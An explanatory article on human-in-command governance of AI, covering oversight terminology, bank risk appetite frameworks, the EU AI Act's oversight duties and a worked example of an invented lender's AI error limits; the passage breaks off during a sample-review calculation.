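# Human-in-command governance of AI: how boards and senior management set and enforce AI risk appetite

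## Three forms of human oversight and the vocabulary of risk appetite

Human-in-command is a form of human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people hold authority over a system as a whole. They decide whether an organisation uses the system, for what purposes and on what conditions, how much risk to accept in exchange for its benefits, and when the system must stop. In a company, this authority belongs to the board of directors, which supervises the business, and to the senior managers who run it. Boards commonly express the amount of risk they will accept as a risk appetite, a term that financial regulators have defined precisely.

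Two older forms of oversight, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, concern narrower decisions. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a panel of advisers called the High-Level Expert Group on AI, define the three forms in this way:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the system's design, and they monitor it while it runs.
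- Human-in-command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

The expert group said that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It also said that human command can include deciding not to use AI in a particular situation, or deciding how much discretion staff keep when they do use it.

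*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the term "human in the loop" to missile-control engineering of the 1950s, where the human was one component of a control system. The "loop" terms reached public policy largely through debates on autonomous weapons. In those debates, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command from weapons that fire by themselves but that an operator can override. The term "human-in-command" emerged later, in European discussions of AI around 2017.

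### The three forms in a bank that lends with AI

An imaginary bank uses an AI model to assess applications for personal and car loans. The model uses each applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing to estimate the chance of default, then recommends approval or refusal. Approvals go out automatically, but refusals go to a loan officer, who is "in the loop" because the bank turns nobody down until the officer has signed.

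A supervisor who watches the error rates across all applications and can pause the model is on the loop. If the supervisor pauses it, the officers go back to assessing loans by hand. The board is in command because it decides whether the bank may assess loans with AI, how much error to accept, and which events require management to withdraw the model.

| | Loan officer (in the loop) | Supervisor (on the loop) | Board (in command) |
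|---|---|---|---|
| Object of decision | One refusal | The model's performance across many loans | The use of AI in lending, and its conditions |
| Timescale | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Months to years, or at once after a serious failure |
| Information needed | The applicant's file and the model's reasons | Error rates and complaints, by product and customer group | Total harm and benefit, legal duties, alternatives, audit findings |
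| Remedy | Overturn the refusal | Pause or correct the model | Tighten the limits, restrict the use, withdraw the model, compensate customers |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish oversight roles by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. A refusal takes effect only if the loan officer acts, so the officer is a "gate". The supervisor is a "switch", because decisions continue unless the supervisor intervenes. The test also shows a gap in the bank's arrangement. Nobody has to sign an approval, so nobody is in the loop for approved loans that the bank should have refused. Whether a human is "in the loop" therefore depends on the type of decision and can vary within a single system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route unaided.

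The board fits Baum and Laux's scheme less neatly. Its role is closest to what they call the anticipatory mode, in which a person sets constraints before the system operates and revises them based on the results. But the scheme covers only systems in operation, so it leaves out a board's largest power, which is to choose not to have such a system.

Each overseer has a different limitation. An officer who reads thirty files a day cannot see that the model refuses one group of customers twice as often as another. The supervisor can see it but has no authority to decide whether the bank should keep lending this way. The board has that authority but will probably never read a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar weaknesses. Approving every decision is the strongest control, but it is also the slowest and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring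 depends on vigilance, which fades. Review from above scales well, but reviewers find harm to individuals late.

The decay of attention matters for banks because a loan officer's signature looks like a solid safeguard. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who miss a model's mistakes because the model is right most of the time. Their concern has experimental support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and a loan officer who opens a file with "refuse" already at the top is in much the same position. For AI agents, which plan and carry out long chains of actions, the same work describes human approval of each action as inherently impossible.

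Loan officers can still provide useful oversight, but command has to decide where their signatures are worth requiring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering: senior review before a system is approved, monitoring while it runs, and human decisions on individual cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. The bank's board might require a signature on every refusal and on every loan above €50,000, and leave small approvals to the supervisor's dashboard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes oversight as layers that work at different speeds, from a radiologist who corrects one report to a developer who retrains the system after weeks of data. It also warns of the illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A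 loan officer with ninety seconds per file is a fair example, and only someone more senior can allow more time.

Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, have similarly suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop.

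The terms are used inconsistently, which can hide who is responsible. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also use bank loans as an example, but they apply "human-in-command" to a loan officer or risk manager who makes the final decision on each application. They match the three forms to levels of risk, with human-in-command for the riskiest uses. Their officer also controls when and how the bank deploys the AI and can pause it if bias appears, powers that few loan officers have. The expert group's definitions separate authority over individual decisions from authority over deployment, which makes it possible to ask who holds each. The meaning of "in the loop" also varies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds separate origins for the term in aviation, in autonomous weapons and in machine learning, where the human's main job may be to supply training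 data.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

A board that allows AI lending "with acceptable error" has not yet decided how much error it will accept. Banking has a vocabulary for setting such limits. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board found that few banks had a risk appetite framework that they and their supervisors could measure and act on, and it later noted that the meaning of the terms varied even inside single institutions. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) set out common definitions. These mainly concern financial risk, but they carry over to AI fairly easily.

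Suppose the imaginary bank handles 40,000 applications a year and counts a refusal as wrongful if the applicant met the bank's own lending rules. All the figures below are invented.

*Risk capacity* is the most risk an institution can take on before it breaches the constraints set by its capital, liquidity, operations, and obligations to customers and others. If the bank has enough staff to find and correct 1,200 wrongful refusals a year, and would fail in its duties to applicants beyond that, its capacity is 1,200 a year. The Financial Stability Board includes technical infrastructure and skill in managing risk among the things that determine capacity, so a rich bank in which nobody understands the model has less capacity than its balance sheet suggests.

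*Risk appetite* is the total amount and types of risk the institution is willing to take, within its capacity, to reach its aims. The board might accept 400 wrongful refusals a year, or 1% of applications, because it judges that the benefit of same-day decisions justifies that many errors. It might accept no refusals of a particular type, such as those based on ethnicity. The gap between 400 and 1,200 leaves a margin for unexpected errors. The current definition, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), adds that the bank decides its appetite in advance, which is important because a board that picks the figure after seeing the results is only describing what happened.

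A *risk appetite statement* puts the appetite in writing, using both numbers and qualitative statements. It should include risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to reputation. For example, the bank could write that it accepts up to 400 wrongful refusals a year and refuses nobody for a reason it cannot explain.

*Risk limits* divide the total among business lines, legal entities and types of risk. The bank could allot 250 wrongful refusals to personal loans and 100 to car loans, and hold 50 in reserve. Other writers use "tolerance" for something similar; the Financial Stability Board noted the overlap and used only "appetite" and "limit". It wants limits that a bank can measure and monitor regularly, and has not simply copied from its competitors or the legal maximum.

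An institution's *risk profile* is the risk it carries at a given moment, both gross and, where appropriate, net of whatever it does to reduce that risk. Suppose that at the current rate the model will recommend 900 wrongful refusals this year and loan officers will catch 590 of them. The gross figure is 900, and the net figure, the number of applicants the bank wrongs, is 310 (190 for personal loans and 120 for car loans). Between full reviews, banks track such figures with key risk indicators, which measure how close a risk is to its limit. One example would be the share of refusals that customers successfully appeal.

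The bank's total of 310 is within its appetite of 400, but car lending has exceeded its limit of 100. Management can reduce the errors in car lending or give it some of the unused allowance from personal loans. The Financial Stability Board permits such a transfer if the total stays within the appetite and the right people approve it. Transferring allowance is cheaper than reducing errors, and a board should probably want to know how often management does it.

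Whether the bank stays within the board's appetite also depends on how many of the model's gross errors the loan officers catch. To keep net errors to 400, they must catch at least 500 of the 900, about 56%. They now catch about 66%. If boredom lowered that to 40%, the bank would wrong 540 applicants, well beyond its appetite, even though the model had not changed. A dashboard that tracked only the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. A board that relies on a human in the loop therefore needs to measure the officers' performance too, which the bank could do by adding known errors to their files and counting how many they overturn.

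### What the board does and what senior management does

The Financial Stability Board divides the work between the board of directors and senior management. The board approves the risk appetite framework and the risk appetite statement. It compares the actual risk profile with the agreed limits, questions managers about activities outside the statement, makes sure that someone acts on breaches, and obtains an independent assessment of whether the framework works. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer turn the appetite into limits for each business line. The chief risk officer monitors those limits independently of the people who earn money from the risk.

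Breaches have to be reported upward. In the bank, the head of car lending would report the figure of 120 to the chief risk officer and senior management. If a material breach threatens to push the institution past its risk appetite, the chief risk officer must report it to the chief executive and the board. Senior management also has to keep the board informed of changes in strategy, legal concerns and matters that whistleblowers raise, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements.

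The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision holds that boards can delegate tasks to committees but not their responsibility for them. It wants banks to set out in advance what happens after a breach, including whom staff must notify and how those who took excessive risks will be disciplined. It also expects boards to make clear that managers who ignore the risk appetite may lose their jobs. Board oversight can still become a formality. The Financial Stability Board observed that some boards merely "receive" or "note" a risk appetite statement that management has approved, and that boards which approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better. It advises supervisors to check the minutes for signs of rubber-stamping.

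Below the board, many organisations sort risk work into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version, the Three Lines Model, which it revised in 2020. The first line consists of the people who provide the product and manage its risks day to day. In the bank, this is the lending department, with its loan officers and the supervisor of the model. The second line provides expertise on risk and challenges the first line, so a risk team would test the model before launch and dispute the lending department's error figures. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and answers to the board, which appoints and dismisses its head. The board sets the risk appetite and is not one of the three lines.

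The standards differ on how independent the risk team should be. The Basel Committee requires a risk function independent of the business line. The IIA allows organisations to blend the two roles, and holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. On the IIA's view, a board that wants an independent opinion on its company's AI must get it from internal audit or an external assessor. If internal audit is, or recently was, responsible for the controls being assessed, the opinion must come from a qualified third party.

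The three lines of defense model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% of all respondents and 96% of those at financial institutions had adopted the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk to an acceptable level. Critics point out that first-line staff have often had more reason to pursue profit than to reduce risk, and that risk teams may lack the skill to challenge them or may see only what the business chooses to show. Schuett still thinks the model could help AI companies if they implement it well. In 2022, he found no sign that the large technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it.

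A bank could have all of these parts on paper and still keep a faulty model running through a profitable year. Four questions help to tell whether an organisation really commands its AI. Who can start, restrict and stop the system? Does the organisation state the risk it accepts in numbers, in descriptions, or as a promise to use good judgement? What makes that statement binding on people who stand to gain by ignoring it? What happened when events tested it?

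## The European Union: from a 2017 opinion to the AI Act

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the institutions of the European Union (EU) on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups. On 31 May 2017 it voted 159 to 3, with 14 abstentions, to adopt *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion it had written on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, from the committee's Workers' Group, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. The opinion recommended a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times.

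Muller went further in the EESC's press release, arguing that people should be in command of "if, when and how" they use AI in daily life, words that do not appear in the opinion. She meant that people have to control the technology and also decide which tasks to hand over, whether they want AI to provide care or make medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy. The last of these is a question about risk appetite, although Muller put it to society as a whole and not to company boards.

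The opinion comes closest to her phrase in a passage on transparency, where the EESC wanted someone to determine which decisions people may and may not leave to AI, and when human intervention is desirable or should be compulsory. The EESC did not say who should determine this, but it wanted policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society groups to set the safety requirements together.

From the start, the EESC used "human-in-command" in more than one sense. In its passages on work, the term also described an employee who works alongside a machine and keeps enough autonomy and control over the job. A year later, Solal (2018) reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* that Muller wanted people to make high-risk decisions, with a machine's help if necessary. A machine could make other decisions, but only if a human "in command" could explain its reasons.

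According to Solal, Muller also said that the European Commission had taken up almost all of her suggestions. In June 2018 the Commission set up the expert group whose guidelines define the three forms of oversight. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 52 experts published a draft in December 2018, received feedback from more than 500 commenters, and finished in April 2019. The first of their seven requirements was human agency and oversight.

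The guidelines narrowed Muller's phrase "if, when and how" to "when and how", and gave the choice not to use AI as an example of what command can include. They also tied command to a particular system, whereas Muller had spoken of AI in general. The guidelines were voluntary, and Smuha writes that the group added practical tools partly because such guidelines can turn into an empty public relations exercise.

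### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU made human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems in the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act classes many systems used in credit scoring, hiring, education and medicine as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which builds or sells a system, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The imaginary bank that assesses loan applications with AI would be a deployer of a high-risk system.

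Article 14 is mainly about design. In the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

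- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The bank could still send out small approvals automatically, as long as someone could monitor and stop the model. Article 14 comes closest to requiring in-the-loop control in its rule on remote biometric identification, the use of systems that recognise people at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and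 asylum when the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 gives overseers the technical ability to override an AI system, which is different from permission to do so. For example, a loan officer's manager may complain whenever anyone presses the override button. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This authority presumably covers every ability listed in Article 14, since those abilities would otherwise be pointless. But Article 26 does not define authority, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It is unclear whether a loan officer with ninety seconds per file has "the necessary support".

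### Who has the power not to use a system

Article 14 repeats a phrase from the 2019 guidelines, under which human-in-command includes the ability to decide when and how to use a system "in any particular situation". Article 14 gives the people assigned to oversight the ability to decide against using a system "in any particular situation", and in a bank these people could well be junior staff. On this reading, the Act moved the power not to use a system from the organisation's leadership to the operator.

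The claim is too strong. The guidelines never reserved the power for leaders, and nothing in the Act takes it away from them. The bank's board can decline to buy the model, restrict it to car loans or withdraw it, whatever the loan officers think. But the claim does identify a real difference, because the operator's power to refuse the system in a single case now has a legal basis, while the decision about the system as a whole is still largely left to the leadership.

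Several duties nevertheless reach management, because they require decisions that an operator cannot make:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assign oversight (Article 26) | All deployers of high-risk systems | Choose competent overseers, and give them training, authority and support |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | All deployers of high-risk systems | Suspend the system and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, if normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
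| Tell the workforce (Article 26) | Employers | Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
| Reject unregistered systems (Article 26) | Public authorities and EU bodies | Do not use a system that is missing from the EU database |
| Assess the effects first (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and notify the authorities of the results |

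The duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to requiring human command. It applies to the whole system, and the deployer must suspend use once it has reason to think that the risk exists. A loan officer could not carry out this duty, because someone has to review errors across thousands of applications, judge whether they amount to a risk in the legal sense, and find enough staff to assess loans by hand the next morning.

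These duties fall on "the deployer", meaning the organisation. Articles 14, 26 and 27 mention neither boards nor chief executives, so each organisation has to decide who will carry out the duties. Financial institutions are a partial exception, because they satisfy the Act's duty to monitor a system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. To work out who should monitor the model, the bank therefore has to look to financial regulation, which sets out the board's responsibilities much more clearly.

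The three articles also do not set a numerical limit of the kind a risk appetite would include. The bank must suspend the model if it becomes dangerous enough, but it does not have to decide in advance that, say, 400 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable and 500 are not. A board that acts only when the duty to suspend applies has accepted every level of risk below that threshold, probably without discussing it.

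### Assessment before first use

Article 27 is the provision most directly concerned with whether to use an AI system at all. It applies before a deployer first uses a system, when it is easiest to decide against it. In its original wording, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page reproduces, the deployer must describe where, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The bank would have to do all this because it uses AI to assess creditworthiness. Most private companies that use high-risk systems, such as a retailer that screens job applicants, would not have to.

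Article 27 does not require anyone to approve the assessment or make a decision based on it. A deployer that found serious risks could notify the authority and go ahead, provided no other rule prevented it. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. That saves work, but it means the company selling the system may have written the analysis of whether it is harmful.

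*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, welcomes the assessments as a step towards protecting rights, but warns that their limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards could make them fall short. The criticism seems fair. Article 27 requires the deployers it covers to write down the likely harm before the system starts, but does not ensure that anyone with the power to stop the project reads the document.

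None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. It gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates:

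- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The amendment also weakened a duty on providers and deployers of any AI system, who previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" and now only have to take measures that support its development. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to be competent and trained. How much authority an overseer needs, and when a deployer must suspend a system, will remain untested until at least the end of 2027.

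### Two incompatible uses of "human-in-command"

None of the Act's three oversight articles uses the term "human-in-command", so the Act does not settle what it means. The 2019 guidelines use it for a layer of governance above individual decisions, while some other writing on oversight uses it for the most intensive form of case-by-case control, in which a person approves everything the system does.

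Kandikatla and Radeljić use human-in-command in both senses in a single paper, where their loan officer holds the powers of both a reviewer and a board. In their introduction, human-in-command provides "governance-level accountability", with people holding ultimate authority over a system's objectives. They then illustrate it with a clinical trial in which an AI system predicts safety risks from patient data. A researcher reviews the predictions, considers the balance of risk and benefit, data integrity and clinical relevance, and then approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations.

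Their example of human-in-the-loop control also comes from a clinical trial. The AI system screens potential participants, and a researcher reviews its selections in light of each person's health, medical history and other medication. In both examples, the researcher compares the system's output with other evidence and decides whether to accept it. By Baum and Laux's test, both researchers are gates, because the system's recommendation has no effect until the researcher acts.

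The safety researcher's decision may be more serious, but the form of oversight is the same. Command over the trial's AI would mean deciding whether the trial should rely on AI to predict safety risks at all, how many missed warnings would be too many, and who would then withdraw the system. Those decisions would normally go to the organisation running the trial and to the ethics committee and regulators that approve it. Correcting the AI's predictions, however accurately, does not give the researcher authority over those decisions.

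The ambiguity affects the paper's recommendations too. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approvals typically need human-in-the-loop review, then assign bank loan approvals to human-in-command a few pages later. For self-driving cars, they propose that safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance require human-in-the-loop confirmation or "strict" human-in-command authority. If command means approving each action, neither option would work, since the car would hit the obstacle before anyone could respond. If it means governance, the proposal is sensible, because the manufacturer would decide beforehand when the car may brake by itself and change the rule if the results were bad.

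*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published by the testing and certification company SGS, has the same problem. Its definition of human-in-command begins with people who supervise a system's operation and "deployment status", which sounds like governance, but then equates the term with active human involvement in every decision. Its examples are using a calculator, translating a particular text in an app, and correcting spelling or grammar. The drawbacks it lists include a very high workload, boredom, fatigue and human bias, which are problems for someone who checks outputs all day, not for a board.

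The white paper by Kopeinik and colleagues ranks forms of oversight by how much people do, from human-in-command, where they do the most, to human-out-of-the-loop, where they do almost nothing. Governance does not fit on this scale. Suppose the bank automated all its small loans, while its board set error limits, received monthly figures and could withdraw the model. The bank would have human-in-command in the guidelines' sense but would be close to the opposite end of the white paper's scale. Now suppose officers signed every decision of a model that the lending department had installed without telling the board. On that scale, this would be the fullest possible oversight, although nobody with authority over the whole system had decided to use it.

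Kopeinik and colleagues acknowledge that the terminology is vague and that its various meanings usually conflict. The guidelines' meaning is more useful, mainly because case-by-case approval already has a name. The other meaning is also risky in practice, because a company could claim that humans are in command on the grounds that it employs many reviewers, while leaving the decision about the system itself to whoever happened to buy it.

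### Green's case for institutional oversight

The distinction matters because the best-known criticism of human oversight concerns people who review individual decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies on government use of algorithms and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some insist that staff keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. The paper then compares what the policies expect of people with research on how people work with algorithms.

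He concluded that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. They may defer to bad advice, override good advice, or let their own biases determine which advice they follow. The second is that even ineffective oversight can help an agency defend adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm, because an official is supposed to catch the errors. The vendor and the agency can then blame that official when something goes wrong.

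Green acknowledged that staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had some success in recognising when their risk-scoring tool was wrong. But an agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well, particularly if they have less time or information. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he makes the same point about overseers of the algorithms that control spam in Google's Gmail, who have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

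Green's proposed replacement is institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Second, the public must be able to review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if that process approves the justification. This is close to human-in-command as the guidelines define it. Green uses "human oversight" only for oversight at the moment of decision, so his criticism applies to the loan officer and, if anything, strengthens the case for a decision higher up.

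Article 27 of the AI Act resembles a weak form of Green's first stage. Deployers have to describe their human oversight, whereas Green would make them produce evidence that the oversight works. The article has no equivalent of his second stage, since neither the authority that receives the results nor the public has to approve them.

Regulators could narrow the first gap through how they check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that the bank's model has a stop button and that its officers have attended a course, while an empirical study could measure how many wrongful refusals the officers catch. Green's evidence suggests that a system could easily pass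 the checklist and fail the empirical study. A regulator with limited money will be tempted to use the checklist.

Recent work supports Green's diagnosis more than his remedy. Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, agree that oversight by individuals fails easily. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a much harder standard than having a person present. They would keep the individual overseer but add other layers of oversight, including compliance officers who can order a model to be retrained. One organisation could do all of this without a public vote. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test whether it improves oversight.

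### Whether institutions escape the same weakness

Institutions do have some advantages over an individual reviewer. A committee that meets before a system is adopted can spend weeks on one decision. It can see error rates for whole groups of people, commission an independent trial and reject the system. It does not have to stay alert through thirty files a day, so fading attention is a much smaller problem for it than for the loan officer.

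But committees can also defer to a confident project team, much as an officer defers to a confident model. They usually depend on documents from people who want the project to go ahead, and someone may already have signed a supplier contract. The Financial Stability Board has criticised boards that merely "note" a risk appetite statement, which is the same rubber-stamping at a higher level. An institution's mistake also does more damage, because a board that approves a bad model may wrong thousands of applicants before anyone looks at it again, while an officer who misses an error wrongs only one.

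Green's answer to these problems is public approval, which brings in people with no stake in the project. A private bank has no electorate, so the closest substitutes are probably a regulator, an external assessor and an internal audit department that answers to the board. There is little evidence for them. Green shows that individual oversight fails, but his case for institutions rests mostly on reasoning about what they could do better. Schuett found that the three lines model also lacks good evidence. The claim that boards catch errors should require as much proof as the claim that loan officers do.

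A bank can address both problems by testing the overseers. Besides planting errors in the loan officers' files, it can check how long the report took to reach the board the last time the figures exceeded a limit, whether the directors asked for anything beyond management's own account, and whether the model kept running in the meantime. This second check is possible only if the board has set a measurable limit.

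## A lender's board writes an AI risk appetite statement: a worked example

A board that wants a measurable limit on AI errors can use the principles that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued in 2013 to decide who should write it. The FSB wrote them mainly for the largest banks, but smaller lenders, insurers and securities firms can apply them in proportion to their size.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an FSB consultation report, proposes 12 practices. The first, according to the law firm Linklaters, is that the board and senior management align AI adoption with the institution's business model, risk appetite and strategy. In slides presented in July 2026, the FSB describes the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard.

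### Who drafts, approves and checks the statement

The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, who turn the board's appetite into limits, also draft the statement that the board approves. The independent assessment of the framework can come from internal audit or an outside firm. The 2013 principles give each role more specific duties:

| Role | Before approval | After approval |
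|---|---|---|
| Board | Check that the appetite fits the strategy, the risk capacity and the pay scheme | Consider the appetite when deciding on acquisitions and new products; fund risk management, audit and the IT that measures risk |
| Chief executive | Propose an appetite with the other two chiefs | Set a policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches |
| Chief risk officer | Propose the appetite and obtain the board's approval | Make sure that the methods of measuring risk are sound |
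| Chief financial officer | Propose the appetite | Build it into business planning and pay |
| Heads of business lines | Contribute what they know of the risks | Manage their own risks, and leave the risk team free to do its work |
| Independent assessor | None | Check that staff notice and report breaches; test the measurements; judge whether to bring in outside expertise |

In a survey by Bank Director (2026), a publication for bank boards, more than half of respondents said their bank's board sets the risk appetite, while management develops the strategic plan for the board to approve. Almost a quarter said the board and management drive the process together.

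Whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence. Directors who receive a draft with a figure of 0.5% will probably argue for 0.4% or 0.6%, and may never ask whether the figure measures the right kind of error. They could ask for two or three drafts with different figures, and an estimate of what each would cost.

Before drafting the statement, the board needs to know where the organisation already uses AI. *Setting an AI risk appetite* (Kolich, 2025) recommends that boards ask management for a stocktake, then extend their existing risk appetite statement rather than create a new process. The stocktake may show that staff hardly use AI because they do not know whether the board supports it. An appetite statement can therefore encourage risk-taking as well as restrain it.

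### What an effective statement contains

The FSB lists eight things that an effective risk appetite statement should do:

- record the main information and assumptions behind the business plans at the time of approval;
- connect to the institution's strategy, its capital and financial plans, and its pay scheme;
- establish how much risk the institution will accept, taking into account the interests of customers, its duty to shareholders and regulatory requirements;
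- set a maximum for each material risk and for risk overall;
- include quantitative measures that the institution can divide into limits and add up again;
- explain in words why it takes or avoids certain risks, with some boundary or indicator that makes them possible to monitor;
- ensure that the strategy and limits of each business line fit the statement as a whole;
- look ahead, using stress tests to find out which events might push the institution past its appetite or capacity.

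AI makes the record of assumptions important, though it is easy to skip. A board may approve an error limit because a test on last year's applicants went well. If the vendor retrains the model, or the lender starts to advertise to students, the test no longer shows how the system performs in use. A written record of what the board assumed gives someone a reason to reconsider the limit.

The risk appetite statement has to be easy to understand. The FSB accepts that an institution may spread its appetite over several documents, as long as the board still gets a concise overview. It also treats the number of limits as a trade-off, because each extra limit covers more risk but costs money to monitor.

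### The invented lender's statement

Suppose that a lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year. Its own model assesses 160,000 of them, and a vendor's model assesses the other 40,000. The lender is invented, as are all its figures. Its board adds three sentences about AI to its risk appetite statement:

- Prohibition: "We do not use AI to find people in financial difficulty and offer them more credit."
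- Qualitative boundary: "We accept somewhat higher credit losses so that applicants with short credit histories do not bear an outsized share of wrongful refusals."
- Number: "We wrongly decline at most 0.5% of applications a year."

The prohibition allows no breaches, even profitable ones. Zero is a realistic limit because the lender controls the banned practice. Zero would be a poor target for wrongful refusals, because the lender could rule them out only by approving every applicant. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because an organisation cannot prevent every failure. The lender's risk team can check compliance with the prohibition by looking at which data the marketing models use and which customers they select.

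The qualitative boundary needs an indicator, or nobody can tell when the lender has crossed it. Each quarter, the risk team could report the rate of wrongful refusals among applicants with short credit histories, next to the rate for everyone else.

The number allows 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, which is 0.5% of 200,000. The chief executive and the risk and finance chiefs divide it between the two models and hold some back:

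| | Limit per year | Warning at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's own model | 600 | 480 |
| Vendor's model | 200 | 160 |
| Reserve | 200 | none |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

If both models reach their limits, the total reaches its warning level of 800 before the lender has used any of the reserve. But a warning based on accumulated errors may come late. If the lender's own model wrongly declined 100 people a month, the count would pass the warning level of 480 in the fifth month and reach the limit at the end of the sixth. The FSB wants limits to rest on forward-looking assumptions, so the lender should convert the figures into monthly rates. For its own model, 40 wrongful declines a month triggers the warning, and more than 50 a month would lead to a breach of the limit if it continued.

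A stress test might begin with an ordinary year, in which the lender's own model wrongly declines 450 people and the vendor's model 150. If a recession doubled the errors of the lender's own model, the total would rise from 600 to 1,050, just over the appetite. The board would then know in advance that it needs extra reviewers in a recession.

The vendor's model needs separate attention. The FSB holds that a risk appetite framework should cover outsourcing suppliers, even though the institution does not directly control them. NIST notes that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that uses its system, and may not disclose how. A vendor that advertises "97% accuracy" has told the lender almost nothing about how often the model wrongly refuses applicants. The contract should give the lender the right to see each decision and the data behind it, so that its own staff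 can re-check them.

### A sample that cannot settle the question

The lender can identify wrongful refusals only by re-examining files, so at the end of the year experienced staff re-assess a random sample of 2,000 decisions without seeing the model's recommendations. They find 14 wrongful refusals, or 0.7%. At that rate, the lender wrongly declined 1,400 people, 400 more than the board allows.

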